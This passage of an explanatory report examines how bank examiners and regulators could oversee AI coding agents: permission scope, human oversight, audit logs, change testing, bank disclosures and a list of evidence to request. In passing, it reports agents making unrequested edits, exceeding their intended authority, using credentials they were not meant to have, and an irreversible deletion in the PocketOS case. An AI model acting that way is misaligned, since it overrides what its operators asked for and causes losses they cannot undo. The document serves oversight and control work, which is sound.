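After each edit to an instruction file, the bank could rerun a fixed set of test tasks and fully reassess the agent only if the results get worse. A full reassessment every time would be excessive. The set has to be fairly large. Suppose an update raises the share of tasks with unrequested edits from 5% to 15%. With 20 tasks, the bank would expect one such task before the update and three after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 200 tasks, it would expect 10 and 30, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

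**Permission scope.** The OCC suggests that banks may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an intruder could get in or do damage. This view also makes sense for accidents, because a token can allow far more than its owner intended, as the founder of PocketOS discovered. An examiner should therefore test what a credential can do rather than rely on a policy describing its intended use.

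Permissions also determine which kind of human oversight can work. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene in practice. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone monitoring it to stop. The bank needs prior approval or a built-in delay like Railway's for actions it can't reverse.

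**Auditability.** The assurance pillar includes a component on documentation and auditability, along with components on testing, vendors and internal audit. The data governance component covers data that AI creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. If a bank has not extended Claude Code's default retention period, an examiner who arrives in December and picks a change from June will find no local session log for it.

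The OCC also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An average can hide those events. If a bank reported that 99% of its agents' changes went live without an incident, the rounding edit would be counted in that 99% until somebody noticed the missing cents.

### State examinations and routine federal questions

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most state-chartered banks are small, and several of the largest US banks have national charters and are supervised by the OCC. In September the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

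PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes state regulators as beginning to define AI oversight inside financial technology companies as well as banks. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by mid-November state regulators were making this oversight part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how institutions document their use of AI. This could matter a good deal to nonbank lenders, because the main federal rule for them has only one short line on change management.

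A small bank often buys its main banking software instead of writing it, so it may run code written by its vendor's coding agents even if it has none of its own. The useful questions for such a bank are whether the vendor uses agents, who at the vendor approves their changes, and whether the contract lets the bank see the evidence. Without that evidence, the bank would rely on the vendor's assurance, as TSB's chief information officer relied on a letter from SABIS.

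Federal examiners raised the subject without waiting for the OCC's framework. In August, CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) reported that they were asking every bank, regardless of size, how it governs the AI systems that the April guidance leaves out. CIMCON is a vendor that benefits when banks worry about examinations, but its account is consistent with the earlier press reports that examiners were asking about AI in routine exams.

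To help banks prepare, the Treasury Department issued an AI lexicon and an AI risk management framework for financial services in February, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). A shared vocabulary can help because "agent", "model" and "material change" all have several meanings. A bank can answer an examiner's question accurately and still mislead the examiner if the two use a word differently.

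### Other regulators

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act beyond the scope and authority the user intended, which comes close to describing unrequested changes. It also warned that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, track their actions and restrict their behaviour. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules are binding and apply whatever technology a broker uses.

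In November 2025, Singapore's regulator, MAS, also proposed guidelines on AI risk management, which would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The firm would also need controls on human oversight, testing and change management. Reliance is a useful addition to the OCC's factors because a team that has stopped reading its agent's diffs relies on the agent more than its written procedures suggest.

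Hong Kong's securities regulator issued a circular in November 2024 on the use of generative AI language models in the activities it regulates. The regulator holds senior management responsible and expects a person to check the output in high-risk uses such as investment advice. Such a check works better for a paragraph of advice than for a 2,000-line code change.

Most of the binding rules are older or more general. In Australia, the prudential regulator's standard CPS 230 has required banks since July 2025 to maintain effective controls over operational risks, whether or not AI is involved. In the UK, the FCA has said it does not plan extra rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, including those that make senior managers personally accountable.

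In addition to DORA, the EU has a binding law on AI, the AI Act. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its duties for such systems are being phased in. Writing code is not on the high-risk list, so a bank's coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, but it might edit a system that does. The Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". This includes a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance. An agent could conceivably make such a modification by changing how a credit-scoring system fills in missing incomes, without anyone at the bank asking it to.

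### What banks say they do

Several large banks have described how they use AI to write or review code, though mostly to explain productivity gains. Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, spoke to CNBC in July 2025 about a trial of Devin, a coding agent from Cognition. BNY described its "digital employees" to the Wall Street Journal that summer. Citi gave figures on automated code review when it announced results in October 2025.

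In the table, "announced" means the bank described a plan, and "described in use" means it said the control was operating. A control would count as "measured" if the bank had published how well it worked.

| Bank | Reported use | Control | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Hundreds of instances of Devin at first, perhaps thousands later, beside about 12,000 human developers | Developers supervise the agents' work | Announced |
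| BNY | Digital employees, including some that repair weaknesses in code | Each has its own login and a human manager, and works within one team | Described in use |
| Citi | About a million automated code reviews in 2025 by October | AI checks developers' code | Described in use |

None of these controls has been measured for how well it catches faults. Citi estimated that its reviews freed about 100,000 hours of developers' time a week, but that estimate doesn't show how many faults the reviews caught or missed. JPMorgan Chase likewise told Reuters in March 2025 that a coding assistant had made its engineers 10% to 20% more efficient. An examiner would want to know how many of the extra changes contained edits that nobody requested.

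BNY's arrangement is the most informative about control. Because each agent has its own login, an auditor can distinguish its actions from a person's. Limiting each instance to one team restricts the damage it can do, and naming a manager establishes who is accountable. But a team's login could still have write access to a function that ten teams share, so the examiner would need to see the login's permissions.

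These statements are more than a year old, and the banks' use of agents has probably grown a lot since. Press accounts of controls also need checking with the firm. Amazon, for example, denies introducing a reported rule that required senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

The open-source group FINOS publishes a free AI governance framework that pairs risks with controls. The agent risks it lists include an agent getting around the limits on its authority, and an agent finding and using credentials it was not meant to have. The PocketOS case involved both. The matching controls include least privilege and an audit record of the agent's decisions. A bank that adopts the framework has a good checklist, but an examiner still has to find out which of the controls the bank is running.

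### The dispute over light guidance

Supporters of light guidance argue that examiners can already regulate AI. They include Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. She also said she was working with regulators in other countries to emphasise innovation in banking.

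Coding agents support this argument because the existing rules on software changes already cover their work. A detailed rule on agents would also become outdated quickly. If the agencies had written one in early 2025, it might have focused on tools that suggest a few lines at a time, and banks would now be filling in forms about those tools even though the main risk is no longer there.

The state attorneys general disagree and have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, Pape reports. In the UK, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see" approach that it said exposed consumers to serious harm. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities.

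The American Banker opinion piece on the April guidance also points to rising legal risk, citing a report by Gallagher Re and MIT. The report found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. There were probably few such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so even a modest rise in their number would produce a large percentage. The insurance finding is the more useful warning, since a bank may assume that its policy covers an agent's mistakes and learn otherwise only after a loss.

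Some observers had expected more from the OCC. In May, its semiannual risk report described how AI was changing the threat of fraud and cyberattacks, and Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took this as a sign that guidance on governing AI was coming. In November, the OCC issued a guide for examiners, full of "may" and "could". The guide shows banks which questions to expect but not which answers are good enough. Two examiners could review the same agent register and reach different conclusions, and the bank would have no written standard to point to.

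The dispute matters when an examiner finds a weak control that has not yet caused a large loss. The OCC and FDIC's August rule would probably still let examiners formally require a fix for an agent with write access to a large bank's live database, since the agent could do material financial harm. It probably would not let them require one for repeated rounding edits worth $30,000 each, unless the examiner could show that the same gap might allow much larger changes.

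On balance, the case for a separate rulebook on coding agents is weak because most of the duties already exist. The critics have a stronger argument about evidence. Regulators could require banks to keep a record of what each agent was asked to do and what it did, whichever model or product the bank uses. Supporters of light regulation would have few objections beyond storage costs and the privacy risk of keeping the logs.

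### Evidence an examiner could request

None of the following requires new powers or a detailed knowledge of how language models work:

1. **The register of coding agents**, with each agent's owner, model, framework, permissions and systems. The examiner can compare it with the accounts that opened pull requests last month, to look for agents that nobody registered.
2. **The full record of ten agent-written changes**, which the examiner picks from the list of deployments. Each should have a ticket, an authorised scope, a diff, an independent approval and a session log.
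3. **The results of the bank's scope checks for the last quarter**, including how many unrequested edits they found and what happened to each. A bank that reports none at all has probably not looked hard enough.
4. **A demonstration in a test environment** in which the agent's account tries to edit a protected test, merge its own pull request and write to a copy of the live database. All three attempts should fail.
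5. **The file on the last change of model, framework or standing instructions**, with the test results from before and after.
6. **The log of the last shutdown drill**, showing how long the agent's credentials kept working after somebody decided to stop it.
7. **The list of emergency changes still awaiting their later review**, with the name of whoever extended each deadline.
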